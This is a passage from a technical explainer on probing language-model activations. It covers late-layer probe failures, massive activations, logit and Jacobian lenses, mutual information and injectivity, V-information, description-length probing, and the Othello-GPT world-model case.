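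A perfect linear probe exists, which gives the noise a weight of 0 and the signal a weight of 10. Now fit a probe on 100 sentences, with labels of +1 and −1, by minimising the average squared error plus the sum of the squared weights. In a sample this small, the noise will typically have a correlation of about 0.1 with the labels by luck. If it is exactly 0.1, the results are:

| Probe | Weight on noise | Weight on signal | Noise in the output (standard deviation) | Signal in the output | Accuracy on new sentences |
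|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 0 | 10 | 0 | ±1 | 100% |
| Penalty, raw vectors | 0.00099 | 0.098 | 0.099 | ±0.0098 | 54% |
| Penalty, standardised vectors | 0.025 | 0.499 | 0.025 | ±0.499 | 100% |

On the raw vectors, a weight of 10 would add 100 to the penalty to remove an average squared error of 1. The fit therefore keeps the signal's weight so small that even a very small weight on the noise contributes more to the output. Standardising puts both coordinates on the same scale, so the probe can use the signal with a smaller weight and a lower penalty. The vectors contain the same information in all three rows.

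Growth in the residual stream has a similar effect. Lad and colleagues found that the norm of feed-forward outputs increases with depth and is largest in the final layers. A signal that an early layer wrote may keep its original size while the rest of the stream grows.

Rescaling coordinates can't destroy linear information, so researchers can test whether scaling caused a low late-layer score by standardising the activations and refitting the probe. They can standardise each layer using means and standard deviations from the training sentences, and choose the penalty separately for each layer on held-out data. If the late-layer score recovers, scaling was the problem. Standardising can also make the probe worse, because it enlarges small coordinates that hold only noise. Scaling may partly explain why Odonnat and colleagues got better scores from the normalised feed-forward input than from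 the residual stream at the same depth, though they didn't isolate this cause.

Individual tokens can have far more extreme values. Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*, found some activations up to 100,000 times larger than others. In the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, these occur in two fixed coordinates, at the first token and at the first full stop or line break. They are nearly the same whatever the input, and the model needs them as a kind of built-in constant. Mao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models*, found that a single coordinate in the input to one feed-forward module controls whether these activations appear.

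They cause two practical problems for probing:

- **Averaging over tokens.** If the first token has a value of 10,000 in some coordinate and the other tokens have almost nothing there, the average is about 500 for a text of 20 tokens and 200 for one of 50. The largest coordinate of the averaged vector then mostly measures the length of the text. Leaving the first token out of the average helps, and so does excluding any other token with a massive value.
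- **Saving the vectors.** Gemma 3's massive activations exceed 65,536, according to *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs* (2025), which is beyond the range of the common 16-bit format float16. A researcher who saves vectors in that format can get infinite values.

Extreme values also occur in earlier layers. Timkey and van Schijndel found that GPT-2's vectors at the first position pointed in nearly the same direction from layer 2 to layer 11, so extreme values alone can't explain a drop in probe performance that starts near the final layer.

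### Some large directions barely affect the output

Moving the residual vector in some directions changes the token scores a lot after the unembedding matrix is applied, while moving it in others hardly changes them. A late module can still use these weaker directions to adjust the model's confidence, because the model normalises the vector before the unembedding.

Suppose that a vector has two coordinates, that normalising divides it by its length, and that the unembedding uses only the first coordinate. Suppose also that token a's score exceeds token b's by 4 times the normalised first coordinate. The vector (3, 0) has length 3 and normalises to (1, 0), so the difference in scores is 4 and token a gets a probability of 98.2%. If a late module adds 4 to the second coordinate, the vector becomes (3, 4), which has length 5 and normalises to (0.6, 0.8). Token a is still more likely than token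 b, but the difference in scores falls to 2.4 and token a's probability to 91.7%.

That second coordinate also varies widely for reasons unrelated to tense, so it affects a tense probe the same way the noise coordinate does in the scaling example. It could still be the best signal in the vector for a probe of the model's uncertainty.

The evidence for this in work on late layers is indirect. Lad and colleagues suggest that suppression neurons may calibrate confidence, and in some Pythia models the intermediate predictions become less certain in the final layers. But they identified suppression neurons by their strong direct effect on some token scores, so those neurons don't write only into directions that the unembedding gives little weight. Timkey and van Schijndel provide more direct evidence: when they set the dominant coordinates to zero in the last layers of GPT-2 and XLNet, the next-token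 predictions barely changed. But they zeroed the coordinates through the parameters of the normalisation step, which act after the division by length, so their test would have missed the kind of effect on confidence shown in the example.

Large variation along directions that have little effect on the token scores can lower a late-layer probe's score. To check for this, a researcher can use a singular value decomposition of the unembedding matrix to rank directions by how much a step along each one changes the token scores. The researcher can then split every vector into a high-ranking part and a low-ranking part and train a probe on each. If the high-ranking part alone gives a better score than the whole vector, large variation in the low-ranking part was lowering the probe's score.

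### Attention mixes the positions

In late layers, the vector at the position of *cat* also contains information that attention has added from many other tokens. In *On Identifiability in Transformers*, Brunner, Liu and colleagues (2019) measured each input token's influence on each vector in BERT by how much the vector changed when the token's embedding changed slightly. The position's own token had a median share of 30.6% of the total influence after the first layer, 14.4% after the sixth and 10.7% after the twelfth and last. In the last two layers, some other token had more influence than the position's own in 30% of cases.

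A token can have a small share of the influence on a vector and still be easy to identify from it. Brunner and colleagues tested this on the same vectors by training a linear map from each layer's vectors back to the input embeddings, then picking the closest embedding in the text. At the last layer, this identified the right token 93% of the time, while chance would be around 2%. Two things made the task easier. The choice was only among one text's tokens (58 on average), and BERT's input embeddings also include the token's position.

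The encoding of token identity changes with depth. A map trained on layer 1 identified fewer than 70% of tokens at layers 11 and 12. A probe trained on an early layer can therefore fail on a late one even though a new probe trained on the late layer would succeed.

Tokens can also be recovered from GPT-2's last layer, though with a much more elaborate method than a linear probe. In *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States*, Słowikowski and Majewski (2026) searched for an input whose last-layer vectors matched a given set. They recovered 10-token prompts exactly in 66.9% of cases, and in 97.5% when the search considered more candidates for each token. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (2025) describes an algorithm that rebuilds the exact prompt from all the vectors at one layer. So the falling curves for next-token models show how easily a given method can extract the current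 token, not whether the layer as a whole still determines it.

Attention can lower a probe's score at a labeled word by moving the useful information to another position, which in a GPT-style model must be a later one. To test for this, researchers can train probes with the same labels at the word, at the next few tokens and at the end of the sentence. If the score at the word falls with depth while the score at a later position rises, attention has moved the information.

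### Reading vectors as words

Lenses are an alternative to probes that need no labels. They turn an intermediate vector into a ranked list of tokens from the vocabulary.

The simplest is the logit lens, which treats a middle layer as though it were the last and applies the model's own final step to its vector h (W is the unembedding matrix):

logit lens(h) = softmax(W · norm(h))

The logit lens works reasonably well in late layers, where few modules remain to change the vector. Hewitt argues that the architecture gives no reason to trust it in middle layers, because no linear relation connects those layers to the output. The tuned lens tries to fix this by training a linear map for each layer so that the lens's output matches the model's final prediction as closely as possible.

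The Jacobian lens is a newer method from Anthropic, introduced by Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. Instead of training a map to match the output, they measure what the later layers do with small changes. The Jacobian is a matrix that gives the change in each coordinate of the final vector per small change in each coordinate of an earlier one. They average it over 1,000 prompts, over every position t, and over every position t′ from t onwards:

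J = average of ∂h(final layer, position t′) / ∂h(this layer, position t)

Jacobian lens(h) = softmax(W · norm(J h))

If J is the identity matrix, the Jacobian lens is the same as the logit lens. To see how the two can differ, suppose a model stores "Paris" along coordinate 1 in its middle layers, and later layers add three times coordinate 1 to coordinate 2, which the unembedding uses to score "Paris". The logit lens gives the middle-layer vector (1, 0) a score of 0 for "Paris". J maps this vector to (1, 3), so the Jacobian lens gives it a score of 3 (leaving out the normalisation).

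Because of the averaging, the lens picks up what a vector tends to make the model say, whether next or later. When Gurnee and colleagues asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to concentrate on citrus fruits while copying a sentence about an old painting, the lens's top word in the middle of "crookedly" was "orange" across a range of layers. They also report that the tuned lens tends to miss such intermediate content and predict the output instead, because it was trained to match the output.

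Gurnee and colleagues' main result is that a small part of each vector has an outsized role in what the model can report and reason about. This part, which they call the J-space, consists of combinations of a few lens directions, usually no more than 25, and never accounted for more than 10% of the variance in the activations. In one experiment, the model had to think of an item in a category, such as a sport, and then name it. They split the model's representation of each item into a part inside the J-space and a part outside it, then replaced only one of those parts with the matching part from another item. Swapping the inside part put the new item among the model's top five answers in 59% of trials, against 5% for the outside part. Removing the strongest lens directions brought accuracy on two-step reasoning questions close to zero in the heaviest version, but hardly affected tasks such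 as classifying sentiment.

Between about 38% and 92% of the way through Sonnet 4.5, the readouts often contain abstract words that persist across tokens. In the last few layers, they switch quite suddenly to the next token. In the "crookedly" example, the readout changes from "orange" to "edly". Voita and colleagues measured the same change in a far smaller model.

A lens can also miss properties that the model is using. When the model had to continue a passage set in the past, it used the right tense, but "past" never appeared in the readout. The word did appear when the model was asked for the time of the events. So the absence of a word from a lens readout doesn't show that the property is absent from the vector. The lens also covers only concepts that have a single-token name.

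### How much the last layers contribute

The last layers can strongly affect a model's predictions, which makes a drop in probe scores there less puzzling. Lad and colleagues tested each layer's contribution by deleting it or swapping it with its neighbour, without retraining the model. The models kept 72 to 95% of their original prediction accuracy, and deleting middle layers did especially little harm. But deleting the first layer was catastrophic in every model they tested this way. Swapping the last two layers did similar damage in Pythia, while GPT-2 largely kept its predictions.

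A known weakness of these experiments is that deleting a layer gives the next one an input unlike any in training, so some of the damage may come from that mismatch rather than from losing the layer's computation. But the Jacobian lens, which doesn't delete anything, also suggests that important computation happens near the end. In Sonnet 4.5, the agreement between the lens's top words and the model's actual next token rises slowly through the middle layers, then jumps in the last few.

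Lad and colleagues cite earlier work on BERT-style models in which pruning the final layers left most of the performance intact. Much of what a model's last layers do may therefore serve its training task, and a researcher with a different question can often do without them. This is a good reason to include layers at 60 to 90% depth in any probing experiment on a GPT-style model, and not to treat the last layer's output as a summary of the earlier layers.

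## Does a failed probe show that the information is absent?

A failed probe usually doesn't show that the information is absent, if "information" has its strict mathematical meaning. For most properties that researchers probe for, every layer of a language model, including the last, almost certainly still determines the right label. A failure can show the weaker claim that one kind of probe, trained on a certain amount of data, could not extract the label. Researchers can define and measure this claim precisely.

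### Information in the strict sense

Information theory measures uncertainty in bits. The uncertainty about a label T is its entropy,

H(T) = −Σ p(t) log₂ p(t)

where p(t) is the probability of label t. If past and present tense are equally common, the entropy is 1 bit. Suppose that seeing the vector R always makes one of the tenses 90% likely. The remaining entropy, H(T | R), is then 0.47 bits. The mutual information between label and vector is the difference:

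I(T; R) = H(T) − H(T | R) = 1 − 0.47 = 0.53 bits

Mutual information is zero only if the vector and the label are statistically independent. It does not depend on how hard it is to work out the label from the vector.

The data-processing inequality is a basic theorem about this quantity. If Z is computed from R alone, then

I(T; Z) ≤ I(T; R)

Anyone who has R can compute Z, so Z gives them no new information about T. A transformer computes the vectors of layer 13 from those of layer 12, so the full set at layer 13 can't carry more information about the input than the full set at layer 12. Similarly, probes did much better on the later blocks of ResNet-50 because those blocks had made existing information about the image easier for a linear classifier to use, without adding any.

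The inequality applies to all the positions in a layer together. A single position, such as BERT's CLS token, can gain information from the others through attention. So if a probe's score at one token rises with depth, new information may have arrived there, or information already there may have become easier to read.

Choi, Jung and Watanabe (2023), in *Understanding Probe Behaviors Through Variational Bounds of Mutual Information*, studied this gap between information and readability in XLS-R, a speech model with 24 transformer layers. They trained linear probes to recognise which of 76 words a recording contained, and converted each probe's error into an estimate of mutual information. The estimates peaked in the middle layers. They then replaced the linear probe at each layer with all the model's later layers, trained further on the same task. This gave higher estimates, which suggests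 that the later layers still carry the word information in a nonlinear form. Even these estimates fell steeply near the end, where few layers remain to serve as the probe. Some of the difference between the two methods may come from averaging, because Choi and colleagues averaged each recording's vectors over time before applying the linear probe, while the retrained layers presumably received the whole sequence.

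### What a probe's score implies about mutual information

Estimating mutual information directly is a notoriously hard problem when the vectors have many coordinates, as *Bird's Eye* (2021) points out. Tiago Pimentel and colleagues showed in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* that a probe gives a lower bound instead. The bound uses the probe's cross-entropy, the average of −log₂ of the probability that it gives to the correct label. Cross-entropy has two parts:

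cross-entropy = H(T | R) + the probe's own error

The second part measures how far the probe's probabilities are from the true ones, and it can't be negative. Therefore

I(T; R) ≥ H(T) − cross-entropy

For English parts of speech, the entropy was 3.61 bits and the best probe on BERT had a cross-entropy of 0.23 bits, so BERT's vectors carried at least 3.38 bits of information about part of speech. Suppose that a tense probe fails completely and assigns each tense a probability of 0.5 for every sentence. Its cross-entropy is 1 bit, the same as the entropy of the label, so the lower bound is 0. That bound holds for any vector, so the failed probe doesn't show whether information about tense is absent.

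Since any probe can only underestimate the information, Pimentel and colleagues recommend using the most accurate one available, however complex. But even powerful probes can miss information. The team compared BERT with fastText, which gives each word one fixed vector regardless of context. If BERT's vectors are all different, each one determines its word, so it must carry at least as much information about part of speech as the word's fastText vector. Yet in six of the eleven languages, the probes extracted less of this information from BERT. In Basque, the best of 50 neural networks for each model left 0.36 bits of uncertainty about part of speech with BERT and 0.29 with fastText. Taken literally, these figures would mean that BERT had lost information that its vectors must still contain.

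Pimentel and colleagues went further and argued that if every sentence produces different vectors, BERT's vectors for a sentence, taken together, carry exactly as much information about syntax as the sentence does. In principle, someone could work back from the vectors to the sentence and then label it. A perfect probe would therefore reveal facts about language but nothing about BERT. They suggested studying how easily a probe can extract a property, but left it to others to define "ease of extraction".

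### Why the last layer still determines the prompt

In 2020, the claim that different sentences always produce different vectors was an assumption, though a plausible one. Giorgos Nikolaou and colleagues later proved a version of it for GPT-style models in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*. A function is injective if it never gives two inputs the same output. Their theorem has four main assumptions:

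- The model has a finite vocabulary and a maximum prompt length.
- Its components are real-analytic, which is a strong form of smoothness. The common GELU activation function qualifies, but ReLU, which has a corner at zero, doesn't.
- The initial weights come from a continuous random distribution, such as a Gaussian.
- Training consists of a finite number of gradient descent steps, with step sizes between 0 and 1.

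Under these assumptions, with probability one, any two different prompts produce different final vectors at their last token.

A model with a single weight w shows why. If prompt A produces the output w² and prompt B produces w + 2, the outputs are equal only when w is 2 or −1. A weight drawn from a Gaussian has zero probability of being exactly either number. In a real transformer, the squared distance between two prompts' vectors is a real-analytic function of all the weights. Such a function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set with no volume, like a curve in a plane. Nikolaou and colleagues rule out the first possibility by constructing weights that separate the two prompts. They also prove that gradient descent almost surely never moves the weights into the set with no volume.

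They checked the result on real models by comparing the last-token vectors of 100,000 prompts, or about 5 billion pairs, and found no two identical at any layer. They then took the ten prompts with the closest vectors and added every possible next token to each. In Gemma 3 this gave about 343 billion pairs, and again no two vectors were identical. The smallest distance between two prompts in Llama 3.1 8B was 0.001 at the first layer, 0.129 in the middle and 0.620 at the last. Most of this increase comes from the vectors getting longer. Von Strauss (2025), in *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness*, found that distances stay roughly constant with depth once they are divided by the average length of the vectors. Late layers therefore don't seem any closer to giving two prompts the same vector. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) extends the proof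 to the model's next-token probabilities, so the information in the prompt is still present after the unembedding.

If the last vector determines the words of the input, strict absence is the wrong hypothesis for most probe failures. The tense of a sentence, for example, depends only on its words, so the vector also determines the tense. The mutual information I(T; R) between the tense T and the vector R then equals the entropy H(T), and the hypothesis that the vector carries no information about tense is false regardless of how a probe performs. Nikolaou and colleagues write that when probes fail, "it is not because the information is missing".

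The theorem guarantees only that some function from vectors to labels exists. One such function is a table that lists the vector of every possible prompt with its label. For 20-token prompts and a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, the table would need about 10⁹⁴ rows. A probe could not learn the missing rows from the ones in its training data.

The same reasoning applies to answers that the model hasn't worked out yet. If the first layer's vector at the end of "What is 37 × 48?" determines the prompt, then in the strict sense it carries full information about the answer, 1,776, even though the first layer hasn't done the multiplication. Information in this sense therefore can't show whether a layer has computed the answer or only kept the question.

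*Language Model Memory and Memory Models for Language* (2026) therefore counts a model as invertible only if someone can find the inverse in practice. Nikolaou and colleagues can do this if they have the vectors at every position. Their algorithm tries possible first tokens until one reproduces the first vector, then does the same for the second, and so on. It exactly recovered all 100 of their 20-token test prompts from GPT-2. They leave to future work an efficient way to recover a prompt from the last vector alone.

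In *Rep2Text*, Zhao, He and colleagues (2025) attempted this harder task, aiming only for approximate recovery. They used 640,000 Wikipedia passages to train a network that converts the last token's vector into input for a second language model, which then writes out the text. On new 16-token passages, they recovered about half the words from Llama 3.1 8B at its best layer, the tenth of 32. They recovered a smaller share from longer passages. They did better with Gemma 7B, where the best layer was the 26th, close to the end of the model. So how easily a prompt can be read from one vector varies a great deal between models and layers, even where the theorem applies equally to all of them.

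### Where the guarantee stops

The theorem concerns the last token's vector, and a vector at an earlier position depends only on the text up to that point. In "The film that we saw yesterday was dull", the vector at "film" contains information about the film being dull only to the extent that the opening words predict it. A sentiment probe at that position could fail because the information is missing. The theorem also doesn't directly cover BERT, averages over tokens, or the output of a single attention module.

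The proof uses exact real numbers, but computers store numbers with limited precision. Von Strauss tested how much this matters by rounding the saved vectors of up to 100,000 prompts. There were still no collisions with 8 bits per coordinate, but with 4 bits, 1,713 pairs of prompts became identical in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, mostly in the deeper layers. Extreme coordinates probably explain part of this, because von Strauss spaced the rounding levels evenly over the full range of values in each layer. If the largest value is 150, 4-bit rounding has steps of 300/15 = 20, and every coordinate between −10 and 10 becomes zero. Saving late-layer vectors this coarsely can destroy information that the model had.

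Rounding the weights is less harmful, because the vectors can still take very many values. Nikolaou and colleagues found no collisions in models with 4-bit weights. Von Strauss also notes that the proof that training preserves injectivity does not cover training with clipping or low-precision updates, so for many real models the collision tests are more direct evidence.

Finally, some properties aren't determined by the prompt. Suppose a researcher probes for the age group of the person who wrote a text, and the words carry only 0.1 bits of information about it. By the data-processing inequality, no layer can carry more than 0.1 bits. The words could even carry no information about age group, but then no layer would carry any either, so this couldn't explain why a probe works at layer 16 and fails at layer 24.

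### Accessible information

If strict information is nearly always present, researchers need a measure that depends on what a probe can do. Yilun Xu and colleagues proposed one in 2020, in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*. They first fix a class of probes, V, such as all logistic regressions. They then replace entropy with the lowest average cross-entropy that any probe in the class can achieve:

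H_V(T | R) = minimum over f in V of the average of −log₂ f(t | r)

I_V(R → T) = H_V(T) − H_V(T | R)

Here f(t | r) is the probability that probe f assigns to the correct label t after seeing the vector r, and H_V(T) is the same minimum for probes that see no vector. The result is the V-information, which equals mutual information if V contains every possible function.

With a smaller class, V-information can rise or fall from layer to layer. Suppose a middle layer has two coordinates. The first is the tense, +1 for past and −1 for present, and the second is an unrelated property that is also +1 or −1. A later layer multiplies the first coordinate by the second and leaves the second unchanged.

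| Tense | Unrelated property | Middle layer | Late layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Past | +1 | (1, 1) | (1, 1) |
| Past | −1 | (1, −1) | (−1, −1) |
| Present | +1 | (−1, 1) | (−1, 1) |
| Present | −1 | (−1, −1) | (1, −1) |

If all four cases are equally common, a logistic regression on the middle layer needs only the first coordinate to extract the full 1 bit. In the late layer, the two coordinates have the same sign for past-tense sentences and opposite signs for present-tense sentences. The logistic regression with the lowest cross-entropy gives every sentence a probability of 0.5, so the V-information is 0. The mutual information is still 1 bit, and a probe with one hidden layer could extract all of it. A linear probe would fail on the late layer no matter how much data the researcher collected.

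V-information assumes that the researcher has found the best probe in the class, which may take more labelled data than anyone has. Elena Voita and Ivan Titov took the amount of data into account in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020). They asked how many bits it would take to send the labels to someone who already has the vectors. In the online version of their method, the sender works in blocks:

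1. Send the first block of labels without a probe, which costs 1 bit per label for two equally likely classes.
2. Train a probe on that block.
3. Send the next block using the probe's probabilities. A correct label with probability p costs −log₂ p bits, so confident, correct predictions are cheap.
4. Retrain on everything sent so far, and repeat until all the labels have been sent.

The receiver can train the same probes from the labels it has received so far, so the sender never has to transmit the probes. The total number of bits sent is the description length, or code length. It is short if the probe learns the task from few examples.

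Take invented figures for 1,000 sentences. Suppose that probes trained on all of them reach 95% accuracy at both layer 12 and layer 24.

| Sentences sent | Training sentences so far | Layer 12: bits per label | Layer 12: total | Layer 24: bits per label | Layer 24: total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–100 | 0 | 1.0 | 100 | 1.0 | 100 |
| 101–200 | 100 | 0.5 | 50 | 0.9 | 90 |
| 201–400 | 200 | 0.4 | 80 | 0.8 | 160 |
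| 401–1,000 | 400 | 0.3 | 180 | 0.6 | 360 |
| All | | | 410 | | 710 |

Both probes reach the same final accuracy, but layer 24 needs 300 more bits because its probe learns more slowly. A researcher with only 100 training sentences could easily have reported a null result at layer 24 and a success at layer 12.

Voita and Titov found that ELMo's code lengths were much shorter than those of a randomly initialised network, even where the two had similar accuracy. Ray Choudhury and Kalra (2023), in *Implications of Annotation Artifacts in Edge Probing Test Datasets*, argue that flawed test sets explain much of this similarity. In many standard datasets, a large share of the test items also appear in the training data with only one label, so a probe can succeed by memorising them. After they removed such items from a test of grouping words into phrases, a linear probe's accuracy fell by 12% for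 BERT and by 25% for a randomly initialised copy. The random network lost more in 11 of the 17 datasets. Checking for repeated items is therefore worthwhile before reporting that a trained model did no better than a random one, because removing them may reveal a difference in ordinary accuracy, without the use of code lengths.

How fast a probe learns also depends on factors other than the information in its input. In *Classifier Probes May Just Learn from Linear Context Features*, Kunz and Kuhlmann (2020) joined each of ELMo's word embeddings to a copy of itself. This adds no information, but with limited training data the probe did better on the doubled embeddings than on ELMo's first layer, reversing the original ranking. The doubling probably helped because changing the weights on both copies at once works like taking larger training steps. Comparing code lengths across layers or models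 therefore requires care when their vectors differ in size.

### Three views on what a failure shows

Yetman (2025) argues in *Representation in large language models* that a single failed probe is poor evidence that information is absent, because the model may be able to use information that a simple probe can't. Yetman compares this to a scavenger hunt. If a child can follow the clues, an adult surely can too, but a child's failure is little evidence that an adult would fail. Yetman therefore recommends trying many kinds of probe, and regards the failure of all of them as strong, though defeasible, evidence that the information is absent.

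Yetman also notes that failures have an advantage over successes. A successful truth probe may have found another feature that correlates with truth in the dataset. If every probe fails, neither truth nor any such substitute was easy to extract.

But Yetman defines information as mutual information, and on that definition the conclusion is usually wrong. For a property that the prompt determines, at the last token of a GPT-style model, the injectivity theorem implies that the information is there even if every attempted probe fails. The argument works much better for accessible information, and then its strength depends on how different the probes are. Suppose that a property has an even chance of being accessible, that a probe would detect it 80% of the time if it were, and that a probe would report a false success 5% of the time if it weren't. After one failure, the probability that the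 property is accessible falls to

0.2 / (0.2 + 0.95) = 17%

After three independent failures, the probability that the information is present is below 1%. But if all three probes read the same wrong token, the second and third failures add almost no evidence, and the probability stays near 17%.

Yetman suggests that when every probe fails, the model is probably relying on something like a look-up table. This doesn't follow, because the model could be using a nonlinear code that none of the probes could read.

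Kunz and Kuhlmann are much more sceptical. They review the usual baselines, including random labels, plain word embeddings and untrained networks, and argue that none of them justifies a conclusion about whether linguistic structure is present or absent. They worry mainly that a probe may succeed just by identifying the neighbouring words. From BERT's vector for a word, their probe identified the next word 62% of the time at layer 3 and the previous word 51% of the time at layer 2. Accuracy then fell in the higher layers. A part-of-speech probe could therefore get worse in late layers because neighbouring words become harder to identify, whether or not BERT represents parts of speech as such.

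They also found that the amount of training data can reverse a comparison. They compared BERT's sixth layer with its input embeddings on naming the grammatical relation between two words, a task for which the sixth layer is BERT's best. The embeddings did better with up to 1,024 training examples, but the sixth layer did better with more. A researcher who used only the smaller training sets would have concluded that the sixth layer added nothing.

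The theory supports Kunz and Kuhlmann's scepticism about strict claims. Mutual information can't separate "the vector encodes syntax" from "the vector encodes words from which a probe can learn syntax", because the words determine both. A failure can still be evidence of how easily a probe can learn the task from the vectors. Kunz and Kuhlmann allow such conclusions, and V-information and description length give them a definite meaning.

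On a narrower view, a null result is a claim about a specific class of probes, dataset and readout. For example, a researcher would write that logistic regressions trained on 2,000 news sentences extracted less than 0.05 bits about tense from the last token's residual stream at layer 24, not that the layer doesn't encode tense. This claim is compatible with injectivity, and another researcher could test it on new sentences. Extending it from the trained probes to all logistic regressions would require showing that the sample was large enough to find a good one.

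The researcher chooses the probe class, and how relevant a logistic regression is to the model's own computation depends on the layer. In a middle layer, many nonlinear modules still have to act on the vector, so the remaining layers are a more relevant class, as in the experiment by Choi and colleagues. At the end of the model, a linear probe is a natural choice because the unembedding is linear too. A logistic regression has zero V-information only if the average vector is the same for both labels. If that holds for the final normalised vector and tense, then the average log-odds between any two next tokens are also the same for past-tense and present-tense sentences. Tense could still affect individual predictions in ways that cancel out on average, as the signs do in the late layer of the four-case example.

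## When has information been found after a probe missed it?

Researchers have changed the labels, the probe, or the way they recorded the activity and found information that a simpler probe had missed. The best-known case is a small transformer trained on the board game Othello, where changing the labels raised a linear probe's accuracy from about 75% to 99%.

### Othello-GPT

In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on an 8-by-8 board. Each move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a straight line between the new disc and another of the player's discs. The trapped discs then change colour, so one move can affect squares far away.

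Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained an eight-layer GPT-style model on 20 million Othello games made up of random legal moves. Each game was a list of moves, with one token for each of the 60 playable squares (the four centre squares start full). The model never received the rules or a picture of the board. After training, its top prediction was an illegal move only 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% before training. Memorised games can't explain this, because the error rate was still only 0.02% when the training data excluded one of the four possible opening moves, and with it a quarter of all possible games.

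Li and colleagues then trained probes to classify every square as empty, black or white. Linear probes were right 77 to 80% of the time, depending on the layer, compared with 71 to 73% on a randomly initialised copy of the model. Probes with one hidden layer were right 89 to 98% of the time, compared with 74 to 75% on the random copy. They concluded that if the model represented the board, the representation did not have a simple linear form.

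In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) trained new probes on the same model at eight successive depths. They also tried different labels, which recorded whether a disc belonged to the player about to move ("mine") or the opponent ("yours").

| Probe | Labels | First depth | Second | Fifth | Eighth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
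| Linear | Black, white, empty | 62.2% | 74.8% | 75.0% | 74.4% |
| One hidden layer | Black, white, empty | 63.4% | 88.6% | 97.5% | 98.3% |
| Linear | Mine, yours, empty | 90.9% | 94.8% | 99.0% | 99.5% |

For colour alone, the original linear probe's 75% accuracy in the first row is close to a null result. Averaged over the first 59 moves of a game, 34 of the 64 squares are occupied and 30 are empty. A probe that recognised every empty square and guessed the colour of every disc would get 30 + 17 = 47 squares right, or 73.4%. Recognising empty squares is easy, because a square is occupied once its token has appeared. Nanda and colleagues' linear probe did it with 98.9% accuracy after the first attention module. The ease of recognising empty squares also explains why Li and colleagues' linear probes got up to 73% on a random network.

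A little algebra shows why the new labels worked. For one disc, let

- c = +1 if the disc is black and −1 if it is white
- t = +1 if black is about to move and −1 if white is
- m = c × t, which is +1 if the disc belongs to the player about to move and −1 otherwise

Suppose the model stores m along some direction. A linear probe can read m, but recovering c requires multiplying m by t, and a weighted sum can't multiply two coordinates. Each player is about to move in about half the positions, so m averages about 0 for both black and white discs. The best linear probe for colour therefore gives this direction a weight of roughly zero. The late layer in the four-case tense example has the same structure, with t in place of the unrelated property.

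Neel Nanda had already tested this explanation in an earlier write-up of the discovery, *Actually, Othello-GPT Has A Linear Emergent World Representation*. Nanda trained one black-or-white probe on the moves where black was to play and another on the moves where white was. Each probe was nearly perfect, and their directions were nearly opposite, so they cancel when a single probe has to fit all the moves. Nanda speculates that the nonlinear probe computed whose turn it was and reversed its output accordingly.

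The clue came from individual neurons that fired on every other move. One fired on odd moves when square D1 was white and E2 was black, and on even moves when the colours were reversed. Encoding pieces as "mine" and "yours" makes sense in hindsight, because the legal moves stay the same if the players swap colours, so the model needs only one set of rules.

Nanda and colleagues also checked that the new directions affected the model's predictions. They added a vector to the residual stream to change one disc from "yours" to "mine", then compared the model's predicted moves with the legal moves on the edited board. The average number of errors was 0.10, against 2.72 without the edit. Li and colleagues' more complicated edits, which used their nonlinear probe, averaged 0.12. So Li and colleagues had found real information about the board, but they were wrong to infer from the linear probe's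 failure that the representation was nonlinear.

The result also holds in other models. Hazineh, Zhang and Chiu (2023), in *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers*, trained a separate eight-layer model, and their probes reached 75 to 76% accuracy with the colour labels and 91 to 99.5% with the relative ones. Their edits in the last two layers had no apparent effect on the predicted move, even though the probe was most accurate there. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, trained seven language models on the game, including Llama 2 and Mistral, and used an unsupervised method to match the models' internal features to the board with up to 99% accuracy.

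The choice of labels also affected the late-layer drop in accuracy. In Li and colleagues' experiment, which used colour labels, the linear probe's error rate rose from 20.4% after the third layer to 23.1% after the eighth. With the relative labels, accuracy at the last depth was within 0.1 percentage points of the best. A researcher who had used only the colour labels might have concluded that information about the board was being lost in the late layers.

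Nanda and colleagues use Newton's law of gravitation to show that the same code can be linear for one label and nonlinear for another. The force between two objects depends on the square of the distance between them. A neuron whose activation equals the squared distance encodes squared distance linearly but distance nonlinearly.

### Two properties on one axis

A single coordinate can carry one property that a linear probe reads perfectly and another that the same kind of probe misses completely. Let a coordinate x equal a sign, −1 or +1, times a size, 1 or 3. If the four combinations are equally common, x takes these values:

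| x | Sign | Size | x² |
|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | − | Large | 9 |
| −1 | − | Small | 1 |
| 1 | + | Small | 1 |
| 3 | + | Large | 9 |

A threshold at 0 gives the sign every time. To predict the size, a logistic regression has to fit a weight w and a constant b. If both are 0, every case gets a probability of 0.5, and the slope of the loss with respect to w is proportional to

(sum of x for small cases) − (sum of x for large cases) = (−1 + 1) − (−3 + 3) = 0

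The slope with respect to b is also zero, because the classes are equally common. Logistic regression loss is convex (bowl-shaped), so a point with zero slope is its minimum. The trained probe therefore has zero weight and gives every case a probability of 0.5.

All the scores are then tied, so the AUC is 0.5. A nonzero weight also gives an AUC of 0.5. If the weight is positive, the large case at 3 scores above both small cases and the large case at −3 scores below both, so two of the four pairs are in the right order. If the weight is negative, the two large cases trade places and two pairs are still in the right order.

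Yet a single threshold can do better than chance. The rule "large if x is above 2" is right 75% of the time, failing only for −3. Logistic regression doesn't find this rule because it minimises cross-entropy, which penalises the confident mistake at −3 too heavily. Replacing x with x² gives an AUC of 1.

Squaring the values works only if they are centred correctly. If every value shifts up by 2, the large cases are at −1 and 5 and the small ones at 1 and 3. The squares are then 1 and 25 for the large cases and 1 and 9 for the small ones, so the AUC falls to 0.625. A researcher can avoid this by giving the probe both x and x², because (x − 2)² = x² − 4x + 4 is a weighted sum of the two plus a constant.

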